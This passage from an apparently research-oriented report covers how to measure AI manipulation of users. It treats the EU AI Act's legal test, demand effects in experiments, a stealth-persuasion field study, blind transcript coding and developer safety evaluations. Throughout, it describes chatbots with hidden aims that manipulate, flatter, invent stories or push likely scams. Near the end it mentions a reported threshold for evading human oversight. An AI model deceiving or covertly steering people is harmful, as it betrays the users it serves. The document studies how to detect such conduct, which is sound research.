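The measure also misses benevolent manipulation, as in the case of the martini lover whose friends secretly keep her sober. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his top priority is to quit smoking, and it invents a story about a user his age who is dying of lung cancer. He throws away his cigarettes, so his departure score is zero. A group treated this way would probably follow their stated priorities more closely than a neutral arm would, so an evaluator using only this indicator would rate the lying chatbot higher.

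A milder version of this worry applies to the neutral agent in the experiment. Its prompt, like those of the manipulative agents, included an instruction to let people feel that they had reached the conclusion on their own. The favourable shifts it produced would look the same whether it explained the options openly or quietly steered people towards the good one. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people what they thought the agent was doing and examine what it had told them.

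### The legal test in the EU's AI Act

European law contains a close relative of this measure. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans an AI practice only if it meets four conditions together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
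4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

The third condition depends on what people would otherwise have decided, which researchers can estimate with a neutral arm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* allow such evidence. They do not require the distortion to have happened already, as long as an objective assessment, which can draw on existing scientific knowledge and methods, shows that it is likely. Authorities should normally consider an average member of the targeted group, which suits a comparison of averages. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider its effect on a specific individual, and a difference between arms is much less informative about that effect.

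An experiment that found a large shift would still leave two things to prove, one of which is that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission takes an informed decision to require knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits and, among other things, the AI system's possible effects on the person's behaviour. Whether people noticed the influence is therefore relevant, but noticing it doesn't rule out a violation, because the ban also covers techniques that people recognise but can't resist.

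The other is significant harm, which depends on factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One well-off adult losing $130 on a fitness tracker that never arrives would probably not be enough. The same trick might be enough if it were played on a hundred thousand people or on people with very little money. A departure score measures how badly a choice fits someone's priorities, not how much damage it does.

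Because of this threshold, the law also does not prohibit much manipulation, including most of the benevolent kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that manipulation may be acceptable under the Act if no significant harm results. But the legal test is broader than the departure score in one respect, because it counts harm to other people. If a landlord has said that a higher rent is his top priority, and a chatbot tricks him into evicting a family illegally, his choice may fit his stated interests very well and still meet the fourth condition.

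The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two days later, and they have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also predate an addition to Article 5 on sexual and intimate images, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The addition doesn't change the test for manipulation.

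Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. It is therefore still unknown how much weight a regulator or court would give to an experiment like the one by Sabour and colleagues.

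## Demand effects and other distortions in what participants report

Before relying on an experiment like the one by Sabour and colleagues, a regulator would want to know whether people behaved as they would have outside it. Participants know that someone is studying them, and many try to work out why. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne warned that people in experiments try to be "good subjects". In Mummolo and Peterson's summary of his account (*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, 2018), participants take clues from the recruitment notice, the materials and the researchers, infer what the researchers expect, and then try to confirm it. The resulting changes in their answers are called demand effects.

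### Errors in different directions

A participant who rates a statement, talks to a chatbot that argues for it, and then rates the statement again can easily guess that the researchers expect her rating to change. If she changes it to meet that expectation, the measured shift will be larger than the actual change in her belief.

After a debrief that discloses manipulation, a participant who wants to be helpful may say she felt manipulated even if she didn't. Her ratings of pressure will then be too high, and she may give up something she would otherwise have kept. This could partly explain why fewer participants kept the eBook after the debrief.

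People may underreport how much they were influenced because most would rather not think of themselves as easily led. A shopper may deny that a chatbot swayed her, or defend a bad purchase, because regretting it would mean admitting she had been fooled. People also tend to believe that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983.

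Researchers can look for this bias by asking people about the other participants as well as themselves. In a hypothetical study, 400 people who used the same chatbot estimate that it moved them by 3 points on average and the other participants by 9. Any one person could be right, but the two averages can't both be right, because they describe the same 400 people. If a comparison with the neutral arm puts the real effect at 8 points, participants underestimated the influence on themselves. If it puts the effect at 3, they were right about themselves and overestimated the influence on others.

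These errors won't reliably cancel out. If participants exaggerated their belief change and denied being influenced, a study would appear to find large shifts that hardly anyone noticed, which is also what it would find if hidden manipulation had succeeded.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling some participants the hypothesis and seeing whether the results change. Mummolo and Peterson did this with five well-known experiments from political science, in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, people chose between two news items with randomly assigned headlines and sources. Some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In a later version, others read the opposite prediction, with a plausible reason for it.

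About a third of the people who received no hint could afterwards pick out the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by 19 percentage points in the first news experiment. But across the experiments, the predicted effects were no stronger among people who had read the hypothesis than among people who hadn't.

The researchers then offered some people a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the main effect in an experiment about war by 14 points. In samples from a commercial survey company, even the bonus made no detectable difference.

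Mummolo and Peterson also made a pessimistic estimate of demand effects. People who had guessed one experiment's hypothesis without being told it showed a slightly larger effect in the next experiment, although the difference could easily have been chance. If the whole difference came from a wish to help the researchers, demand would have raised the average effect from 18 percentage points to about 21. An error of about 3 points would be small next to the 34-point rise in sponsored choices in the eBook experiment, but larger than the 2-point difference in regret.

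### Putting bounds on demand

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, used statements about the researchers' expectations to calculate how far demand could have distorted a result. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, using 11 standard tasks from economics, such as sharing money with a stranger or deciding how much to invest. Some participants read that the researchers expected people with these instructions to give or invest more than they normally would, and others read that they expected less. A stronger version began "You will do us a favor if you".

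The average gap between the "more" and "less" groups was 0.13 standard deviations with the weaker wording and 0.6 with the stronger wording. In the most sensitive task, the stronger wording produced a gap of more than 1 standard deviation. People can evidently change their behaviour to please researchers when the request is clear enough.

The same method could put bounds on a manipulation rating. Let R⁻ be an arm's average rating when people read that the researchers expect low ratings, and R⁺ its average when they read that the researchers expect high ones. If the ordinary study's own clues are no stronger than these statements, the rating people would give without any demand lies between R⁻ and R⁺. For the difference between two arms, the bounds are:

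lowest difference = R⁻(hidden aim) − R⁺(comparison)

highest difference = R⁺(hidden aim) − R⁻(comparison)

The formulas pair opposite statements because demand effects can differ between arms. A pushy chatbot, unlike a neutral one, may itself suggest to participants that the study is about manipulation. Random assignment can't remove this bias, since the clue comes from the version of the AI that participants are assigned.

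Here are some invented averages for "The assistant tried to manipulate me", on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Arm | Researchers say they expect low ratings | No statement | Researchers say they expect high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Honest persuasion | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Neutral | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Without any statement, the hidden-aim chatbot scores 1.0 points higher than the neutral one. The bounds on that difference are 3.1 − 2.7 = 0.4 and 3.6 − 2.3 = 1.3. Both are above zero, so demand can't account for all of it. The hidden-aim chatbot also scores 0.4 points higher than honest persuasion, and this difference matters most for identifying manipulation. Its bounds are 3.1 − 3.3 = −0.2 and 3.6 − 2.9 = 0.7. That range includes zero, so demand could account for the whole difference.

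Each bound also has a sampling error of about 0.24 points either way, assuming 300 people in each cell and a standard deviation of 1.5. The six cells with statements would require 1,800 people on top of the 900 in the ordinary study. De Quidt and colleagues found a method that needs fewer people, in which the same participants repeat the task at the end with a statement added. In two tasks, this gave similar results to using separate groups.

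The method fails if too many people do the opposite of what the researchers seem to want. In the repeated tasks, about 65% of people moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change, and only 5% moved in the opposite direction.

These figures give a rough idea of how much demand could matter in AI experiments. Belief shifts in the DISARM experiment had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points and 0.6 is about 14. If demand at the weaker level pulled the two groups in opposite directions, it could explain about 6 of the 12 points by which live disclosure reduced the shift. Demand at the stronger level could explain all 12, and repeated warnings about manipulation are a fairly strong hint about what the researchers expect.

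### Why ordinary survey experiments may be a poor guide

Most of this evidence is reassuring. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But questions about manipulation differ in several ways from the tasks in these experiments.

People in a typical survey experiment see only one version of the material and don't know what other participants saw, so they struggle to work out which answer would help the researchers. But someone who has just talked to a chatbot and is then asked "Did the assistant try to manipulate you?" can easily tell what the study is about and which answer would make an interesting finding.

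Inattention may also have kept demand effects out of the earlier experiments. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raises the possibility that inattention is the only reason demand effects didn't appear. A ten-minute conversation requires more attention than a paragraph in a survey. In a nationally representative sample, de Quidt and colleagues found that attentive people responded significantly more to statements about what the researchers expected.

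Online surveys also lack the tone of voice and facial expressions that can reveal which answer a laboratory researcher wants. Talking to a chatbot restores some of that social contact. People who apologised to a companion chatbot for leaving might also be reluctant to call it manipulative, or might slightly overstate how much they agree with it.

The bounding method has a particular problem with manipulation ratings, because telling a participant what researchers expect can change her honest judgment. If she hears that they expect high ratings, she has evidence that the chatbot was manipulative and may sensibly raise her own rating. By contrast, telling her that they expect her to give a stranger more money doesn't change the sum she has to share. The bounds on manipulation ratings will therefore include honest changes of mind as well as attempts to please, and will usually be too wide. The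 method can also fail altogether, because participants who suspect a trick may take "we expect low ratings" as a sign that the researchers are hiding something, and give higher ones.

None of these tests measures people's wish to protect their self-image. Mummolo and Peterson distinguish demand effects from the tendency to give socially approved answers. Bounds on demand effects don't indicate how many people refuse to admit that a machine influenced them.

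### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers often hide a study's purpose behind a cover story. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment on racial attitudes in which participants were told the study was about "people and places in the news". A manipulation study could present itself as a test of shopping assistants. But a cover story is a deception, which the researchers have to justify and later reveal. It may also make participants trust the chatbot more, or lead them to act on another wrong guess about the study's purpose. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about helps researchers find out whether the cover story worked.

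Choices with real consequences make it more expensive to please the researchers. Salvi and colleagues used real books. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured political behaviour as well as attitudes, and its 2026 experiments found sizeable effects on behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the models persuaded people to give more real money to charity than the human experts did, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

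Small stakes, however, may not reduce demand effects much. When de Quidt and colleagues randomly varied whether choices were real or hypothetical, people responded to the researchers' stated expectations about equally either way. Large stakes are expensive and, in a study of harmful advice, hard to justify. Researchers also can't use payments to measure how a conversation felt. Paying people for correctly identifying the AI's aim would give them a reason to answer accurately even if it hurt their pride, but they would also learn from the offer that the AI had an aim.

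Researchers can avoid some distortion for free by putting the questions in a sensible order. People should make their choice and rate their beliefs before they see any question about influence. The questions about influence can then go from general to specific:

1. "How would you describe the conversation?"
2. "What do you think the assistant was trying to do?"
3. "Did it favour any of the options?"
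4. "Which ones?"
5. "Did it try to manipulate you?"

Participants should not be able to change earlier answers. Only the first answer is free of hints from other questions, but it is also the vaguest and the hardest to code. Measuring behaviour before asking the questions also has a drawback, because a shopper who has just decided to keep her book may play down the AI's influence to justify that decision.

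For the regret test, participants in every arm should read the same description of the study before answering again. It could explain that some assistants had instructions to promote certain books and others didn't, without using the word "manipulation". Suppose the average manipulation rating then rises from 2.4 to 3.3 in the neutral arm and from 3.4 to 4.8 in the hidden-aim arm. The description alone raised the neutral arm's rating by 0.9 points, so only 0.5 of the 1.4-point rise in the hidden-aim arm can safely count as a response to what the chatbot did.

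Participants can't fully regret an influence if they don't know whether they experienced it. Researchers can use a second stage of the debrief to tell each participant which version she had, but answers from that stage are more prone to demand effects.

Participants have less reason to remember what the researchers wanted when they are questioned again some weeks later, in a survey that looks unrelated. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, so the whole effect is unlikely to have been a momentary wish to please. The part that disappeared could have come from demand effects, or from people forgetting the arguments or hearing new ones.

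Waiting can also make an effect harder to detect. An effect that has shrunk to 40% of its original size requires about six times as many people to detect (1 / 0.4² = 6.25), and some participants will have dropped out. If the AI gave false information, postponing the debrief for a month also leaves people misled for that long.

The last remedy is to ask different groups different questions, so that a question about pressure can't affect an answer about regret. With five indicators, three arms and 400 people for each combination, the study would need 6,000 people instead of 1,200. It also couldn't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who noticed nothing. A reasonable compromise is to ask most people every question in the best order and ask a smaller random group only the question most vulnerable to distortion.

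### When measuring changes the conversation

In a demand effect, people change their answers to suit the researchers. Measurement can also change what it is meant to measure, which is called reactivity. If a researcher asks someone halfway through a conversation whether the AI is pressuring her, she may become more guarded, and the AI may actually influence her less.

Experiments with warnings show how large this effect could be. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can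 be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

The warnings reduced belief change by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the model would argue for, but this specific warning worked no better than the general one. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not a significant change.

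The estimate of "about half" is less certain than that interval implies. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic, persuasion strategy and type of warning, then combined the percentages. When they combined the results in points, the reduction was 2.1 points out of 100, while unwarned people had moved by an average of 8.4, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so the fractions aren't directly comparable. Some of that 8.4-point movement probably wasn't persuasion, because the model argued against nearly everyone's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

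Demand effects may also have contributed, since people who have just read that AI can manipulate them may guess that the researchers hope they will resist. In the first experiment, participants decided which of two organisations should receive $100, but the researchers averaged this decision with four attitude ratings to produce the outcome measure.

Even so, the result is a good reason not to ask about manipulation early. The general warning only raised the possibility of manipulation, without saying anything about the particular model people were about to use, and a question such as "Is the assistant trying to manipulate you?" raises the same possibility. If an evaluator asked it after every reply, participants might become more alert and harder to influence than ordinary users of the same system. A button for flagging manipulative messages, like the one in the study by Poonsiriwong and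 colleagues, could have a similar effect.

Orchinik and Rand tested warnings, and asking about manipulation may well have a weaker effect. To measure that effect, researchers could ask a random third of participants about manipulation halfway through and compare their belief shift with everyone else's. They should also vary when they ask. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a small study of a chatbot's hidden use of physiological signals, the disclosure always came at the midpoint of the session, so any effect it had on people's ratings is hard to separate from tiredness or growing familiarity with the task.

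Asking about the adviser's motives seems riskier than asking whether it is a machine. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports on an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, or there was no label, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive instructions reduced its influence. Their server never received data on which disclosure a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't have adjusted its arguments to it.

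Warnings don't always work, as the studies of eBook shoppers and biased writing assistants showed, so an early question might also have little effect in some settings. People may be more willing to dispute a chatbot's political claims than its recommendations of novels.

Even rating a belief before the conversation could change what people report afterwards, by making them think about the topic in advance or repeat their first answer to seem consistent. In 2021 Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston concluded that researchers could largely dismiss such worries and should ask before and after whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. Researchers can check for the effect in their own study by omitting the first rating for a random subset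 of each arm. Estimates from this subset are less precise, but nothing has prompted these participants to think about their views beforehand.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

An experiment can also hide the persuasion in a chatbot that people use for their own purposes. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy, without saying so, whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

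Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the stealth effect was 1 percentage point and the overt effect was 21. If the arms were equal in size, the stealth estimate has a margin of error of at most about 0.09 standard deviations, so the true stealth effect is very probably no more than a third of the overt one.

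People in the overt conversation could guess what the researchers hoped to change, while stealth users had few clues, so demand may explain part of the gap between the two effects. But demand would have to be unusually strong to explain the whole gap, which is about 0.33 standard deviations. De Quidt and colleagues found only 0.13 with their weaker statements. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that demand inflates the results of ordinary persuasion experiments tenfold.

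Dose is at least as plausible an explanation. Most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and the stealth version could argue only when they did. The stealth effect (0.034) is about 9% of the overt effect (0.36), which is what we would expect if 9% of the stealth group had one conversation as effective as the overt one and nobody else changed. It could equally mean that everyone in the stealth group met the arguments and they barely worked. Comparing people who raised the topic with people who didn't wouldn't show which explanation is right, because those who raise it may hold firmer views. Researchers could instead randomly vary how often the chatbot brings the policy up.

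The topic affects how much manipulation people are exposed to. People ask chatbots what to buy or how to answer a difficult message far more readily than they ask about tax, so a chatbot with a hidden aim related to shopping or relationships would have many more chances to influence them. The near-zero effect on one economic policy therefore can't be generalized to a chatbot that sells books.

People also pay less attention to a point made in passing while they are trying to finish something else. To separate attention from demand effects, researchers could have everyone discuss the policy with the chatbot but tell only half of them its aim. Both halves would then pay similar attention to the topic. Knowing the aim could also make people resist, so researchers would still need to estimate bounds on demand effects or use a later survey that appears unrelated.

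A field experiment with human persuaders suggests that attention matters a good deal. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (*How social media creators shape mass politics*, 2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months. Some could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content, which rewarded them for watching without drawing attention to politics. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator, and their attitudes moved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

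Creators who seldom mentioned politics had about as much effect as those who mentioned it constantly. Occasional persuasion over several months can evidently work when people are watching closely and trust the source. The comparison with Kalla is loose because the creators were human, the experiment took place during a presidential election, and the videos covered many issues.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared outside them. Both could be right even if demand effects are negligible, because an experiment can accurately measure a conversation's effect on participants and still be a poor guide to its effect on the public if few people would choose to have that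 conversation.

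## Combining target-side measures with text coding in one evaluation

Each measure of manipulation misses something. Ratings of pressure miss flattery, for example, and text codes can miss a flat description of a rival product. Researchers can collect all the measures from the same conversations and see where the results differ. This adds little cost, because most of the expense is in recruiting people to talk to the model.

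### Three versions of one adviser

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model manipulates people who are choosing a savings account. One account pays more interest but locks the money away for a year, and the other allows withdrawals at any time. The same model discusses the same two accounts in three arms:

- In the neutral arm, it has instructions to help the person decide.
- In the honest-persuasion arm, it begins by saying that it will argue for the locked account. It can use only true claims and must answer questions about drawbacks fully.
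- In the hidden-aim arm, it has instructions to promote the locked account without revealing this, and it chooses its own methods.

Both accounts have to be reasonable choices, or the honest adviser would have no good argument to make. This rules out scenarios like those Sabour and colleagues used, in which the model pushed likely scams. Researchers can compare such a model with a neutral one, but not with an honest advocate.

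The second and third arms differ in both openness and truthfulness. A fourth arm, in which the model hides its aim but tells the truth, would show how much each matters. Akbulut and colleagues included a similar arm.

### The order of measurements

1. Participants consent to a study in which an AI may mislead them.
2. They divide 100 points among their priorities, such as interest and easy access, and rate how good a choice the locked account would be for them.
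3. They talk with the model for a minimum number of turns.
4. They rate the account again and make a choice that affects a real payment.
5. They explain what, if anything, changed their minds.
6. They describe the conversation and what the assistant was trying to do, then rate how much pressure they felt.
7. They all read the same account of what the different assistants were told to do, then rate the account and choose again.
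8. They learn which assistant they had, read corrections of any false claims it made, and answer questions to show that they understood.
9. Some weeks later, they rate the account and choose once more.

The first six steps provide belief shift and four of the indicators, and the seventh provides regret. Akbulut and colleagues followed a similar order up to the debrief, which included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. They report no ratings after the debrief, so their study can't show who regretted being influenced.

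### Blind coding

The people or models that code the transcripts shouldn't know which arm a conversation came from or how it affected the target. A coder who knows that the model had a hidden aim is more likely to see a friendly remark as flattery.

Coders can still identify the arm after its name is removed from the file, because the honest adviser announces its aim in the first message. Researchers should delete that announcement and any later reference to it. The target's replies can also reveal the outcome ("OK, you've convinced me"), so coders should first label the model's messages without seeing the replies. They can label the full conversation in a second pass, since some tactics are recognisable only as responses to what the target said.

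Coders can also guess the arm after labelling each transcript. If they guess correctly even for conversations where they found no manipulative cues, either the transcripts still contain a giveaway or the codebook is missing a tactic.

Researchers should set the codebook and the threshold for a flag before anyone sees the outcomes. Otherwise they could try several definitions and keep the one that best matched people's ratings. They should also use different judges for the model's messages and the targets' explanations. If one language model codes both, the same error about what counts as a good reason could make the two measures agree.

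### Does an indicator track manipulation or persuasion?

An indicator that rises with any successful persuasion will be higher in the hidden-aim arm whenever that arm shifts beliefs more. Researchers therefore need similar belief shifts in the honest and hidden-aim arms before they compare the arms' indicators.

Comparing only people from each arm who moved by the same amount can create a difference where none exists, because the arm affects who moves. Suppose half of the participants are open-minded and half are stubborn. Open-minded people rate the pressure at 2 out of 7 and stubborn people at 4, whichever adviser they get. The honest adviser moves 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the stubborn ones, while the hidden-aim adviser moves 60% of each group.

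The average pressure rating across all participants is 3 in both arms. But among people who moved, three quarters of the honest arm are open-minded, compared with half of the hidden-aim arm. The average rating among those who moved is 2.5 in the honest arm and 3.0 in the hidden-aim arm, so the hidden-aim adviser appears to cause more pressure even though it caused no more than the honest one.

A safer method is to match the arms in a pilot. Researchers can adjust the honest adviser, for instance by allowing it a longer conversation, until it shifts beliefs about as much on average as the hidden-aim adviser does. In the main experiment, they compare everyone in the two arms, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. If the shifts still differ, they can repeat the experiment on many topics, plot the difference in the indicator against the difference in belief shift, and estimate the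 indicator's difference where the shifts are equal.

To test whether the indicator adds anything to text coding, researchers can build one score from the text codes alone and another from the codes and the indicator together, then compare how well each distinguishes hidden-aim conversations from honest ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hidden-aim conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers should calculate the AUC on participants whose data they didn't use to build the scores.

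This test doesn't work for awareness. People in the honest arm know the adviser's aim because the adviser told them, so a question about the aim would separate the arms almost perfectly without measuring manipulation. The useful comparison for awareness is between the hidden-aim and neutral arms.

### A four-cell example

In this invented example, each arm contains 500 people. Coders flag a conversation if the model used at least one manipulative cue. A target counts as affected if she moved towards the locked account and then either withdrew after the debrief or could give no true and relevant reason for her new view.

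| | Hidden aim: affected | Hidden aim: not affected | Honest persuasion: affected | Honest persuasion: not affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text flagged | 90 | 110 | 5 | 45 |
| Text not flagged | 60 | 240 | 35 | 415 |

The 90 flagged conversations with affected targets are the strongest evidence of manipulation, although they don't prove that the flagged cues caused the effect. For example, a model could flatter someone to no effect and then persuade her with a misleading comparison that the coders missed.

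Some of the 110 flagged conversations with unaffected targets are failed attempts, such as a threat that the saver laughed off. Others may be coding mistakes, or successful manipulation of people who later defended their choices. A developer would still want to read these transcripts.

In 60 conversations, the coders flagged nothing, yet the target was affected. Misleading true statements and neglect of the alternatives would produce such cases, but so would ordinary second thoughts, which is why the honest arm also has 35 of them. The difference of 25 people, or 5 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 9), is the best estimate of how much text coding missed and the target-side measures caught, but no one can tell which of the 60 people those 25 are.

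Neither method found signs of manipulation in the 240 conversations in the remaining cell. In some, the model may have promoted the account with sound arguments. Others may resemble the eBook experiment, where a shopper could accept a slanted recommendation and stay happy with it.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hidden-aim conversations caught | False alarms in the honest arm |
|---|---|---|
| Text flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
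| Target affected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Either | 260 of 500 (52%) | 85 of 500 (17%) |
| Both | 90 of 500 (18%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |

Adding the target-side measures to text coding catches another 12% of the hidden-aim conversations and raises false alarms by 7 percentage points. The "either" rule would have no advantage if coders could also catch 52% at a false-alarm rate of 17% by lowering their threshold to flag milder cues. The AUC partly addresses this because it is calculated across every threshold the data allow. It rises modestly, from 0.65 for the text flag alone to 0.69 for both measures.

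The choice of rule also depends on how common hidden aims are. If 200 of 10,000 conversations involve a hidden aim and the rest resemble the honest arm, the "either" rule catches 104 of the 200 and raises 1,666 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms are correct. Requiring both signs catches 36 and raises 98 false alarms, so about 27% of the alarms are correct. The "either" rule suits a developer looking for transcripts to study, but a regulator who intends to accuse a company would need something closer to the "both" rule, as well as more evidence.

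### Estimating errors without a gold standard

These calculations count every hidden-aim conversation as manipulation, but the model may have manipulated only some of the 500 people. Doctors have a similar problem when they evaluate two imperfect tests for a disease without a perfect test to check them against. They often use a latent class model, which treats the true condition as unobserved and estimates it from how the tests agree and disagree.

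The simplest version assumes that each conversation is either manipulative or not, and that within each class the two methods make mistakes independently. The hidden-aim table alone isn't enough to fit this model. Its four cells must add up to 500, so it provides three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns: the share of manipulative conversations, and each method's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

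The honest arm can supply two of them. If it contains no manipulation, its figures give the false-alarm rates directly, at 10% for text coding and 8% for the target-side measures. In the hidden-aim arm, the two methods exceed those rates by 0.30 and 0.22. They agree on 18% of conversations, when two unrelated methods with the same totals would agree on 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, so the extra overlap is 0.06. The model then gives:

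share manipulative = (0.30 × 0.22) / (0.30 × 0.22 + 0.06) = 52%

hit rate of text coding = 0.10 + 0.30 / 0.52 = 67%

hit rate of target-side measures = 0.08 + 0.22 / 0.52 = 50%

By these estimates, the model manipulated about half of the people in the hidden-aim arm, and 84% of those cases were detected by at least one method. That is much more encouraging than the 52% in the table of rules.

The same data also fit a very different explanation. Suppose the AI model manipulated all 500 people, crudely in half of the conversations and subtly in the other half. Text coding flags 70% of the crude cases and 10% of the subtle ones, and the target-side measures catch 50% and 10%. This produces exactly the same four cells, but the true hit rates are 40% for text coding and 30% for the target-side measures. The latent class model overstates both because the two methods tend to miss the same cases,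 and it counts only the crude cases as manipulation.

Such correlated errors seem likely here. A crude guilt trip is easy for a coder to identify and for the target to resent, but both can miss skilful flattery. A more complicated model can allow for correlated errors, but it requires more methods or more groups, and its results depend on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data.

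The evaluation would benefit from another method that fails in a different way, such as having a reviewer who knows the hidden aim check the model's claims against the facts. Researchers can also plant known tactics, including subtle ones, in some conversations and count how many each method detects. This gives a true hit rate for those tactics, though a model may use others that nobody thought to plant.

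### How many people a five-point difference requires

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as withdrawing after the debrief, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in the two arms who show the outcome. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

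"Five points" can mean several things, and they have very different costs:

| Difference between two arms | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 45% and 50% choose the promoted account | about 1,560 |
| 7% and 12% are affected without a text flag | about 540 |
| Average belief shifts differ by 5 points out of 100 (standard deviation 22) | about 300 |

The third figure comes from the equivalent formula for averages, n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² / 5². Shares near 50% require the most people because they vary most by chance.

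A three-arm study would need about 4,680 people, or 1,560 per arm, to detect the five-point difference in choices. Testing five indicators gives five chances of a false positive. If the researchers compensate by using a stricter significance threshold of 1% for each test, the same comparison needs about 2,320 people per arm. They would also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts before the follow-up.

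### What developers and public evaluators do now

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for manipulation to the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so can reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

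Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company used this combined approach. Of 610 people in the UK, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative methods it could use, and 189 read flashcards instead. As in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the researchers measured changes in belief and behaviour and counted manipulative cues.

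Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't influence people significantly more. Google relied mainly on the effects on people because its threshold concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. It concluded that the model was well below the threshold.

However, that study was too small to rule out a modest increase. Even if 421 people talked with each of the two models, it could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in an outcome near 50%. It also had no honest-persuasion arm, so its measure of influence included the effect of good arguments. The missing arm matters less for Google's purpose than for a study of manipulation itself, because a fraudster could do harm with a very persuasive model whatever methods the model used.

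In a later, larger Google study, Akbulut and colleagues extended the method to 10,101 people. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was releasing the materials needed to run similar studies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on independent testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's executive summary, where Google says it can't rule out that the model is approaching three thresholds. These concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, not manipulation.

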